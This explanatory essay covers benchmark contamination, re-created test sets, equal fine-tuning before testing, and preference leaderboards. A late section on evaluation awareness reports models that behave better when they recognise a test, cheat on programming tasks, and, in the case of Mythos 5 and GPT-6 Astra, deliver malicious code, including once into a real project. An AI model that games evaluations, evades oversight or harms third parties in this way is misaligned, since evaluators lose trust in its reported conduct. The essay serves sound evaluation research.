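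Several things may explain why the worst case didn't happen. Researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. The models in a contest also tend to be similar and make the same mistakes, so there are fewer distinct models to choose from than the number of submissions suggests. Incentives probably help too. Kaggle entrants know that the private answers decide the final ranking, so inflating the public score gains them little.

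Despite these results, reuse is not always safe. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automatic searches for good training settings, which repeatedly compare candidates on the same validation data. It found overtuning in about 40% of the searches.

### GSM1k, a re-created school mathematics test

Contamination is an added problem with language models. GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a matching set, GSM1k, and kept it private. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and, without help from language models, wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the checks for quality and correct answers. The team then discarded some of these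 so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" reports three checks on whether its new problem set, GSM1k, was as hard as the original, GSM8k. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two older language models, trained on data from before GSM8k existed, also scored about the same on both sets. That last check is weaker, because those models could solve very few such problems, so their scores could not have dropped much even if the new set were harder.

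Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and most of the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, did little or no worse. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models scored substantially lower, which Zhang and colleagues describe as evidence of Goodhart's law.

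Even the models that had overfitted could do arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell 6 points on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Contamination was probably only part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned the text a fairly low probability. Another model family showed almost no gap, although its developers reported that its training data included a few GSM8k problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or used GSM8k scores to choose which version of a model to release.

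The leading models did about as well on the new questions as on the old ones. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a small gap doesn't show that a model's training data was clean.

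### How question difficulty confounds the gap

In most re-tests, researchers have not compared the difficulty of the old and new questions as carefully as in GSM1k. Suppose model X scores 80% on the old questions and 68% on the new ones. The 12-point drop measures the effect of exposure to the old questions only if both sets are equally hard.

A reference model that saw neither set can help. Suppose it scores 55% on the old questions and 47% on the new ones. Its fall of 8 points can't come from exposure, so the new questions are probably harder. Subtracting one fall from the other gives the difference in differences:

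(80 − 68) − (55 − 47) = 4 points

This estimate assumes that the extra difficulty lowers every model's score by the same number of points. Without exposure, X would then have scored 68 + 8 = 76% on the old questions, so its actual score of 80% is 4 points too high.

The CIFAR-10 results show how badly that assumption can fail, since the same new images cost one model 2.9 points and another 12.5. An alternative is to assume that difficulty changes every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Their logarithm is the log-odds, so multiplying the odds by a constant means adding a constant on the log-odds scale. The figures are:

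| | Log-odds on old questions | Log-odds on new questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Reference model | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.32 |

The difference in differences is now 0.31. One way to convert it to points is to apply the reference model's fall to X's old score. This predicts a score of 74.4% on the new questions, but X scored 68%, about 6 points lower. Working backwards from X's new score instead predicts 74.5% on the old questions, which makes its actual score there about 5.5 points too high.

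Neither points nor log-odds are the right scale in general. On CIFAR-10, log-odds fell by 1.06 for the top model and 0.78 for the 31st, so the fall was much closer to constant in log-odds than in points, but still not constant. The skill model above fitted better, and for model X it gives an excess of 5 to 6 points, close to the log-odds figure. The choice of scale matters most when X and the reference model have very different scores, so the best reference is an unexposed model of about the same ability as X.

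All these estimates also assume that the harness is the same for both sets, that X has not seen the new questions, and that the new questions are not harder for reasons specific to X. If they involve more long division, for example, and X is unusually weak at long division, the calculation will overstate the effect of exposure.

The 4-point estimate is also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 questions in each set, its standard error is about 3 points if the models' mistakes are independent, so the true effect could easily be zero. Models often miss the same questions, which would reduce the standard error somewhat.

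### Recent re-tests and rolling benchmarks

Recent re-tests cover AI agents that write software. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the public projects involved, which limits contamination. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code in 89 of these tasks and updates the tests to match. For example, a changed task might require lower-case filenames.

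*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the comparison with two Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, which narrowed Kimi's lead from 8 points to 5.5. These falls of 13 and 16 points are larger than any on GSM1k. But the changed tasks may be harder, and the comparison has no reference model unexposed to the original tasks to show by how much. The results are consistent with heavy overfitting to the original tasks, but they don't establish how much of the fall it explains.

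Shuffling the answer options in existing multiple-choice questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) cites work in which shuffling significantly lowered scores on several language and vision benchmarks. The questions stay equally hard for anyone who knows the answers, so differences in difficulty are much less of a problem than with new questions. A lower score could still come from a general preference for, say, option A rather than from memorisation of the test.

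Rolling benchmarks replace their questions on a schedule, which makes re-testing routine. LiveBench draws its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) reports that LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, and so the whole test in roughly six months. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes ArxivRollBench, which builds a new private test from each six-month batch of research papers in eight fields. Models have to put shuffled text back in order, fill in gaps or predict what comes next. Because the method stays the same, making a new edition takes little work.

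Dated questions also allow a comparison within a single benchmark. LiveCodeBench records when each of its programming problems appeared in a contest, so researchers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. But later contests are also harder, so *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) adds control models whose cutoffs fall after the last problem. These models may have seen every problem, but their exposure doesn't change at the tested model's cutoff, so a fall in their scores there should reflect difficulty alone. This is the same difference-in-differences method, except that the reference models may have seen both sets of problems instead of neither.

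The method can easily suggest a leak where there is none. For one DeepSeek model, the estimated effect at its July 2024 cutoff was +0.051, with a confidence interval from −0.013 to +0.115. The estimates were larger at arbitrary dates in April and May 2024, where a leak tied to the model's cutoff should have had no effect. The researchers therefore did not claim to have found a leak.

Other before-and-after comparisons are harder to interpret. In *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of medical cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly 10 points less on later ones. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could medical knowledge that appeared after the model was trained. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) compares 358 questions from school exams held around June 2025 with questions from March 2026, matched by subject and format, and treats the comparison as a natural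 experiment. However, exam questions matched this way may still differ in difficulty.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that even recently published questions may be contaminated. For example, an exam published this month may reuse a problem from ten years ago. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that new questions soon end up in developers' training data, and that constantly replacing them makes it hard to track progress. If a model scores 60% on LiveBench in January and its successor scores 65% in August, the two have answered almost entirely different questions. Re-testing the January model in August would solve this, provided that it is still available.

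### When rankings survive

Hardt argues that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring how good they are. *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024) treats whether rankings hold outside the original test as a central question. The ImageNet re-creation and his group's ImageNot experiment both support his view. In the ImageNot experiment, the models kept the same order on very different images. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* adds that each model's relative improvement over earlier models also held on the new images.

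The same page reports a theoretical result that, when annotators are unreliable, a benchmark maker who wants a good ranking should collect only one label per item and spend the rest of the budget on more items. Mistaken labels lower every model's score, but they don't favour any model if they affect all models alike.

The skill model shows when this reasoning applies. Suppose that exposure to the old questions helps a model as much as an extra amount of skill *e* would. Its old score then depends on *s* + *e* and its new score only on *s*. Harder questions change μ, which is the same for every model, so they don't change the ranking. The bonus *e* doesn't change it either if every model has the same one. This was roughly true on ImageNet, where models shared training images and the test was public.

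Language models don't share a training set, so *e* can differ from one model to the next. On GSM1k, scores fell by about 0 to 8 points, depending on the model. Differences of that size could reverse a 3-point lead on GSM8k, but not a 15-point lead. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 72% drops below one that stays at 77%. Because models' abilities vary widely, the overall correlation between old and new scores can stay high even when the order of the top few changes. Unequal practice on similar tasks can also change the order, even if no test question has leaked.

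Qin and colleagues recently tested four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, on 20 benchmarks. They counted a question as leaked if a model wrote out the full question and its answer without being shown them. They then recalculated the models' average scores with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
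|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Marking leaked questions wrong moved ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, from first to last. That is too harsh, because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of those questions without the leaks. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.7%, and its real ability to write short programs is surely higher than that. Assuming all four models would have earned the same share of the lost credit without the leaks, ERNIE would still come first if that share were above about 65%, and would come last only if it were below about 52%. Hy3 and DeepSeek, which had few leaks, averaged 78% to 80% on the whole suite, so a share above 65% is quite possible. The leaks make ERNIE's lead untrustworthy, but they don't establish that it is the weakest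 of the four. Finding out would require testing the models on new questions that none of them has seen.

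## Confounding in comparisons of test scores

New questions can expose a model that has memorised the old ones, but they can't correct for practice. A model that has answered thousands of multiple-choice questions in training will do well on new ones too, even if it has no more knowledge than other models. To find out how much of the apparent progress around the end of 2023 came from such practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice and then tested them all again.

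### The 56-model study

The researchers compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, by whether they came from before or after November 2023. They chose that month because developers began around then to mention in their technical reports that they prepared models for benchmark-like tasks. Qwen's developers, for example, mixed instruction data (requests paired with good responses) into the general training text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing benchmark results, which can have a similar effect even if nobody adds practice material.

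Raw scores would favour whichever group had more computing power behind it. The researchers therefore estimated each model's training compute, C, as six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²³ operations. They then fitted this formula to the scores on MMLU and, separately, on GSM8k:

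A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy, from 0 to 1.
- r is the accuracy of pure guessing. It is 0.25 on MMLU, which has four options per question, and practically 0 on GSM8k, where the model has to produce a number.
- c_e is the amount of compute, on the logarithmic scale, at which models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the first term is zero.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C.
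- N is 1 for a model from after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

The fit also includes random noise. It simplifies by treating the lead θ as equal at every scale, but the formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores. Models from one family share much of their training data, so the researchers treated each family as a single group when calculating statistical significance.

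At equal compute, newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8k. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for three passes. The data for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and the data for GSM8k was about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the gap was about half a point on each benchmark and not statistically significant, with the older models slightly ahead on MMLU.

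Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and many went from chance-level scores to well above chance. Newer models improved little, as one would expect if they had already had similar training.

The result held when the researchers moved the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024, and for 36 models that developers had already trained as assistants. To rule out settings that favoured older models, the researchers gave each newer model the learning rate that produced its best MMLU score and left the older models' rates unchanged. The gap moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points. When they divided the models by language instead of date, models trained on both English and Chinese text led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8k, and equal fine-tuning removed most of that lead too.

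### Recreating the gap on purpose

If training on practice material explains the gap between newer and older models, then giving only some older models that training should produce a similar gap. The researchers copied the larger models from before November 2023 and fine-tuned the copies on one pass through the material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8k. These leads are slightly larger than those of the newer models, as expected if some newer models had no such training. When the researchers fine-tuned both the originals and the copies, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

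They also trained a classifier to predict from a model's compute and score whether it was newer or older. The classifier was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8k. After the older models had been trained for the task, it was right only about 52% of the time, close to chance. This is weak evidence by itself because the classifier had so few models to learn from, but it is consistent with the other results.

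A different check used ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Both have four possible answers per question. The usual harness runs them as "cloze" tests: it calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without listing the options in the prompt, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. MMLU prompts instead list all four options, and the model picks one.

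| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format | Gap as multiple choice | Gap as multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. When the format change was reversed by putting MMLU in cloze format, the gap was 0.8 points and no longer significant.

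The newer models' advantage appeared only when they had to choose from a list, which points to practice more than to memorised questions. The questions and correct answers are the same in both formats, so a model that had memorised the answers should have an advantage in both. This isn't quite proof, because a model that had memorised the list of options with the correct letter marked might benefit more in the multiple-choice format. But the material that closed the MMLU gap came from other benchmarks, so it can hardly have given the older models leaked MMLU answers.

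The finding may not carry over to models from 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* showed that some recent base models can write out whole benchmark questions with their answers, so memorisation may now account for more of their scores. Giving all models equal practice would not correct for this, because the other models would learn the skill without having memorised the answers.

### Harder benchmarks

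In June 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, replaced the benchmarks on its leaderboard, partly because of contamination. It considered GPQA safe because access to the questions is restricted, and MuSR safe because it was new. Newer models still scored higher than older ones on both, and on three other benchmarks in the new set. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the models they had already fine-tuned, without preparing new practice material.

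| Benchmark | Newer models' lead at equal compute | Gap after equal fine-tuning | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 1.4 points | 0.2 points | No |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 points | 0.0 points | No |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | No |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge, ten options) | 3.6 points | 2.4 points | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 1.6 points | 1.3 points | Yes |

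Restricting access to GPQA's questions could prevent leaks, but developers could still train models on similar questions. Rolling benchmarks likewise address contamination but not this confounder.

The researchers suggest that the last two gaps remained because the practice material was a poor match for the tests. Most of its questions had four options, while those in MMLU Pro have ten, and it contained much less mathematical notation than MATH Level 5. When they randomly removed six wrong answers from each MMLU Pro question, the gap after fine-tuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. But that is still larger than the significant gap on MATH Level 5, so the result doesn't show that the gap disappeared. Some of the newer models' lead on the harder tests may well be real.

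### Abilities that seem to emerge suddenly

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models seem to lack it entirely and larger ones improve sharply beyond some size. Scores on MMLU and GSM8k show this pattern, which worries people who try to forecast the abilities of larger models. In the formula above, c_e marks the point where the improvement starts.

The compute at which models start to score above guessing depends heavily on whether they have been fine-tuned for the task. Among models from before November 2023, this threshold on MMLU was about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it fell to 5.6 × 10²⁰, which is 23 times less and close to the compute of a model with 410 million parameters. On GSM8k, fine-tuning on 320,000 examples lowered the threshold about 17-fold. MMLU scores also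 rose more regularly with compute after fine-tuning, with a straight line in the logarithm of compute explaining 95% of their variation, up from 63%.

Small models have apparently learned some answers that they can't give in the required format. Some, for instance, are strongly biased towards option A whatever the question. A score at chance level is therefore evidence about how well a model handles the format as much as about what it has learned.

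An earlier explanation for sudden jumps in scores was that researchers measured accuracy. Accuracy gives no credit until the right option becomes the most probable one, so gradual improvement can look sudden. Some researchers therefore recommended the Brier score, which gives partial credit by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp rise on MMLU with the Brier score, while the cloze format gave smoother curves even with accuracy. Practice moved the threshold but did not remove it, at least in the amounts they tried, though it does let researchers predict large models' scores from those of much smaller models.

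### The causal reading

The researchers also set out what one would have to assume in order to say that practice caused the gap. Let T be the amount of practice a model has had, which nobody can observe directly. The date of training, N, affects both compute and practice. Compute can affect practice too, because a larger collection of text is likely to contain more exercises. All three affect accuracy. In simplified form:

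T = f(C) + φN + noise

A = g(C) + ψN + γT + noise

Here f and g are curves that describe the effect of compute, φ is the extra practice that newer models have had, γ is the gain in score per unit of practice, and ψ is the part of the newer models' lead that does not come from practice. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total lead of ψ + γφ at equal compute. Equal fine-tuning sets T to the same value for every model, so the remaining lead is ψ. Subtracting ψ from the original lead gives γφ, the part due to practice.

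| Part of the newer models' lead | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Through practice, γφ | 7.1 points (standard error 1.8) | 16.8 points (standard error 3.2) |
| Everything else, ψ | −0.4 points (standard error 0.9) | 0.0 points (standard error 3.2) |

The estimates of ψ are close to zero, but the one for MMLU is more precise. Its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +1.5 points, so other kinds of progress are unlikely to have added much. The interval for GSM8k runs from about −6 to +6, so newer models could have a real advantage of several points that the study didn't detect.

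This reading depends on two assumptions about fine-tuning. The first is that practice at the end of training works like practice mixed in earlier, which the results with the fine-tuned older models support. The second is that fine-tuning includes so much practice material that more would make no difference. Otherwise, a model that had more practice before fine-tuning would keep some of its advantage. The older models did catch up, which suggests that there was enough material for MMLU and GSM8k.

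The assumption that fine-tuning changes only T is harder to defend. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as familiarity with the test. If newer models had learned that mathematics another way, such as from better textbooks in their training data, fine-tuning would let the older models catch up, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the whole gap to practice.

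### Agreement between rankings

Tune-before-test (its inventors call it "train-before-test") means giving every model the same fine-tuning on task data before scoring it. If unequal practice distorts rankings, the results of different benchmarks should agree more often on which model is better after this fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues, including Hardt, tested this in their study of contradictory rankings, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks that covered language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

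They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares how two benchmarks order every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without fine-tuning, the average τ over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way. With tune-before-test, the average τ was 0.76, which corresponds to about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8k and MathQA, had a τ of 0.55 without fine-tuning, no better than many unrelated tests, and 0.84 with tune-before-test.

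The scores also became simpler. Zhang and colleagues arranged them in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and applied principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The best single combination captured 70% of the variation in the original scores and 86% after tune-before-test. Among the Qwen models alone, it went from 74% to 93%. When one combination captures nearly everything, a model's score on any benchmark is approximately

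score = a + b × g

where *a* and *b* belong to the benchmark and *g* belongs to the model. The number *g* is a latent capability, a general ability that nobody observes directly. It rises with training compute. On this account, many of the specialities that models seem to have are traces of what they happened to practise.

That is plausible for these models, but the choice of models and tests favours finding a single factor. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so size alone would make strong and weak models easy to tell apart on any test. A single factor might explain much less among the top ten commercial models. Most of the benchmarks consist of short multiple-choice questions, and none tests an agent on a long task. The researchers also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as fine-tuning failing to help more than a fifth of the models.

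Fine-tuning itself might create the agreement, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the real text a higher probability. Among base models, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning closely matched the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore seems to reveal a difference that already existed. For models trained as assistants, the average τ was only 0.51, probably because such training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their benchmark scores.

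### A later test on reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have concentrated on training models to reason step by step, and have often reported large gains in mathematics. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) asked whether those gains remain when the models being compared are equally prepared.

Ordinary fine-tuning worked poorly for this. When the researchers fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They replaced fine-tuning with a two-step procedure that needs almost no training data. The model is first trained on a single question with a known answer. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and reinforcement learning rewards the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. To check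 that this didn't just fit the model to the test, they trained on half of the questions and scored the other half, and the two sets of scores were nearly the same.

In the published results, variants of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math that various groups had trained for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After the procedure, this lead almost disappeared. A Llama base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on the MATH500 benchmark, while its reasoning-trained variant fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead.

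Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. But their procedure is itself a short course of reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training being evaluated, so the base model's recovery shows only that the gains take little training to reproduce. Someone who wants a model to solve mathematics problems today would still do better with the one already trained. The "before" scores also come from the original papers, so differences in the evaluation harness may account for part of the change.

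The procedure can itself produce a Goodhart effect. On a benchmark of hospital diagnoses, Wang and Heckel left out the initial worked example for one small model. Because the reward depended only on agreement, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Its votes were almost unanimous, but its accuracy was 25%. With the worked example included, the procedure raised the scores of all the Gemma models they tried, including one that had started below chance.

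### Objections to equal preparation

Practising for a test may give a model real skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely accept this, and compare such practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The training gave runners an advantage, and the organisers let everyone do it instead of banning it. How far this objection applies depends on the benchmark. On MMLU, the newer models' lead nearly disappeared in cloze format, so most of the lead came from being better at answering multiple-choice questions, a skill few users need. There was no similar check on GSM8k, where practice at solving word problems is hard to separate from the ability to solve them.

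Which score to use therefore depends on the decision. Someone who will use a model as it comes should look at its ordinary score, preferably on tasks like their own, because users benefit from whatever practice the developer supplied. Someone choosing a model to adapt for a new job, or asking whether training methods have improved, should look at the score after equal preparation. Zhang and colleagues say much the same, and present tune-before-test as an addition to direct testing. Comparing models after equal preparation can understate real progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B for a similar amount of training compute, so the comparison at equal compute shows no advance, even though the newer model is far smaller and much cheaper to run.

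Fine-tuning may also change what the test measures, and the 16-point spread between data sources shows how much the evaluator's choices can affect scores. In the 56-model study, several of the newer models got worse when fine-tuned with the standard settings, so the researchers lowered the learning rate for them. The perplexity results make it unlikely that the broad rankings are an artefact, but they don't justify trusting a 2-point difference between two fine-tuned models.

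The most serious limit is that some companies don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models, and these often include the models people most want to compare. Zhang and colleagues reply that the fault lies with the companies, which is fair but doesn't help a buyer. They also hope the procedure will encourage companies to open their models to fine-tuning. Many recent benchmarks come without training data, and rewarding the most common answer, as Wang and Heckel do, doesn't suit programming, where many different programs can be correct. Computing time is a smaller problem. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end processors, compared with 400 for testing them, but both are far less than training the models took.

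### When a model recognises the test

Practice affects how well a model can do on a test. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This may matter little on a mathematics benchmark, since the right answer is the same in a test as in real use, although a model could deliberately do badly. It matters much more in tests of conduct, such as whether an agent cheats or causes harm when it has the chance. If newer models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, part of the improvement in their scores comes from recognising the test.

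Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, compares models that behave differently in tests with the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. For a model to count as having a defeat device, he requires that some feature separates tests from real use, that the model's behaviour depends on that feature without anyone disclosing it, and that the model scores better in tests as a result. A model that merely does worse on unfamiliar inputs doesn't qualify. It is useful to distinguish recognising a test from behaving differently in it, because most published measurements cover only recognition, and a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

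*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers placed four models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They found no clear sabotage, but a model might have behaved well because it recognised the scenario as a test. They therefore distinguished two kinds of cue that could reveal a test. Task cues come from what the model has to do, such as an unusually sensitive request. Environment cues come from the surroundings, such as a simulated user who writes oddly or a tool that returns implausible results.

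To separate the effects of the task and the environment, the researchers collected records of their own staff's everyday work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They summarised the tasks in those records and reran the tasks in their simulated environment. Because the tasks were the same, any difference between the two sets of records had to come from the environment. They then showed models one record of each kind and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios ran in the same simulated environment, but the models still judged them more test-like than real work, often citing the high stakes. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing, and the remaining cues came mainly from the tasks.

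Better simulation can't easily remove such cues, because requests to weaken an AI system's safeguards are rare in ordinary work. Souly and colleagues argue that the test can still be informative if such requests occur in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there.

The UK institute measured recognition by asking models directly and by counting how often they mentioned a possible test unprompted. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, cites the UK institute's results for Claude Opus 4.6. When asked, the model identified tests correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only the mentions would have suggested that recognition was falling. The count also depends on access to the model's reasoning. GPT-5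 never mentioned a test in the UK institute's case study, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

By November 2026 the problem had made a large apparent improvement hard to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each tried to send malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Among the company's later models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the later models also suggested much more often that their conduct might be being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the decline reflects better conduct and how much reflects better recognition of tests.

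Recognising a test can also bias a model's results in either direction. A model that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than it would in real use, while one that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. It might attempt this less often in a real network, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

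Models from different developers also differ in how often they recognise tests. In June 2026, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* reported a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Safety comparisons between American and Chinese models from early that year may therefore have been distorted by a gap in evaluation awareness that later nearly closed.

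Changing only the cue isolates its effect on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a programming task that offers an obvious way to cheat, adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
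| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model looks better by 46 points with the line and by 23 without it. The experiment covers a single task, and the author calls the results tentative. The 34% may not show how the model behaves when it has not recognised the trap, since it may have done so without help. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark with a flawed grader.

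Developers rarely publish experiments of this kind. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the method linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so nobody can correct the audit scores for their effect.

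None of these measures establishes how a model behaves in deployment. The institute's records of real work cover mostly routine programming at one organisation, so they can't show how a model would act in the rare situations that the sabotage tests imitate. A model that can't pick out the test when it reads two transcripts might still recognise a test while working, and one that would misbehave only when sure of escaping detection could pass every scenario. Models also sometimes mistake real situations for simulations. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's real software project while describing the people involved as simulated, and OpenAI has found its models suspecting a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its situation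 isn't real.

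## What the records of public preference leaderboards show

On leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, people ask their own questions and say which of two answers they prefer, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, which researchers from several universities started in 2023. It later became LMArena and then Arena. Developers can still influence their rank by choosing which version of a model to publish, by learning what voters like, or by interfering with the votes.

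A high rank is valuable, and running the leaderboard has also become a business. In June 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the operator's paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

### How votes become ratings

A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Chatbot Arena therefore adopted the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports and online games. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the formula:

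P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Here βᵢ is the strength of model i. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts each one to a rating, R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) · β. In terms of ratings, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A model rated 1,300 should therefore beat one rated 1,250 with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)), or 57%. Even if the two models were never compared directly, the method can estimate this from their results against common opponents.

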